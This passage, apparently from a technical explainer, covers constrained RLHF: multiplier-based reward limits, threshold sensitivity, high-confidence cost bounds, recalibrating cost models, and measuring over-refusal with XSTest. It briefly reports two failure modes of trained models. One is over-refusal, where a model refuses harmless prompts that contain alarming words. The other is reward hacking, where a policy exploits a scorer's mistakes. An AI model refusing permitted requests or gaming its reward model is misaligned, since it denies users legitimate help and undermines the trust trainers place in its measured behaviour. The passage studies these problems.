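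The most successful method then held both rewards at the joint peak while keeping the policy as close as possible to the starting model. Its multipliers could turn negative and push a reward back down if it rose past that point. Ordinary PPO with fixed reward weights received ten tuning runs, as many as the search for the peak had used. The constrained method still finished with higher average quality over five runs, and it was more stable when training lasted three times as long.

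The constrained method was sensitive to its thresholds. When they were 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower point. When they were 10% too high, training pushed the rewards past the useful range and quality fell. The constraint therefore replaced the search for weights with a search for fairly accurate thresholds.

Another method adjusted the thresholds during a single run. It achieved strong results in 256,000 training steps, while ten tuning runs and a final run took about 1.4 million. It needs repeated quality measurements during training, which would be expensive with human judges. The range of workable thresholds was also small, so Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the search may have started close to a good pair.

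The study used only one small model and one dataset. The team chose the quality score because it rose and then fell as both rewards increased, not because it matched human preferences. The experiment therefore shows how to use a turning point, but not where it would fall if quality were measured by human preferences. Dai, Chen and colleagues object that such methods keep the policy near the starting model even where the reward model is still reliable.

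#### Allowing for sampling error

A model's mean cost in one sample may fall below the limit by chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. The paper's own method requires high confidence that the model meets it.

Suppose 400 test answers have costs with a standard deviation of 2, so the standard error of the mean is 0.1. If the measured mean is −0.2, the 95% upper bound is −0.04 and the model passes a limit of zero. If the measured mean is −0.1, the bound is 0.06 and the model fails. The margin accounts for random variation in which test answers were chosen, but not for consistent errors in the cost model.

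A constraint on average cost can miss a few very harmful answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor to this approach that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

### Which lessons from length carry over

The same advice on multipliers applies, including small steps, damping and a check for targets that training can't reach. Running averages are more useful when scores are noisy, because a batch that scores badly by chance moves λ.

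When a cost model scores the trait, a limit on its scores is only partly as stable as a limit on length. If the model is retrained and its scores spread half as widely, a limit of −3 becomes as strict as −6 was before. A limit of zero stays equally strict after that change, but not if all the scores shift up or down. The trainer therefore has to recalibrate the limit whenever the cost model changes.

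The trainer can avoid part of this problem by setting the budget relative to a reference answer. If the trainer limits c(x, y) − c(x, y′), where y′ is an acceptable answer to the same prompt, any constant added to both scores cancels. This works even for a score learned only from comparisons, although the policy can still exploit the scorer's mistakes.

Training against harm can also over-correct, making a model refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words. XSTest checks for this with 250 harmless prompts of that kind and 200 harmful ones. According to human reviewers, the Safe RLHF model handled 221 of the harmless prompts and 179 of the harmful ones correctly, and Pandit and colleagues' model handled 225 and 191. Anyone tightening a harm limit should report both numbers, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful prompts.

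A hard limit on each answer is reliable only for traits that can be counted exactly, such as length. A filter that uses a learned harm score blocks only the harm that the scorer detects. A harm limit is also harder for outsiders to check than a length limit, because they need human reviewers or at least a scorer that was not used in training.
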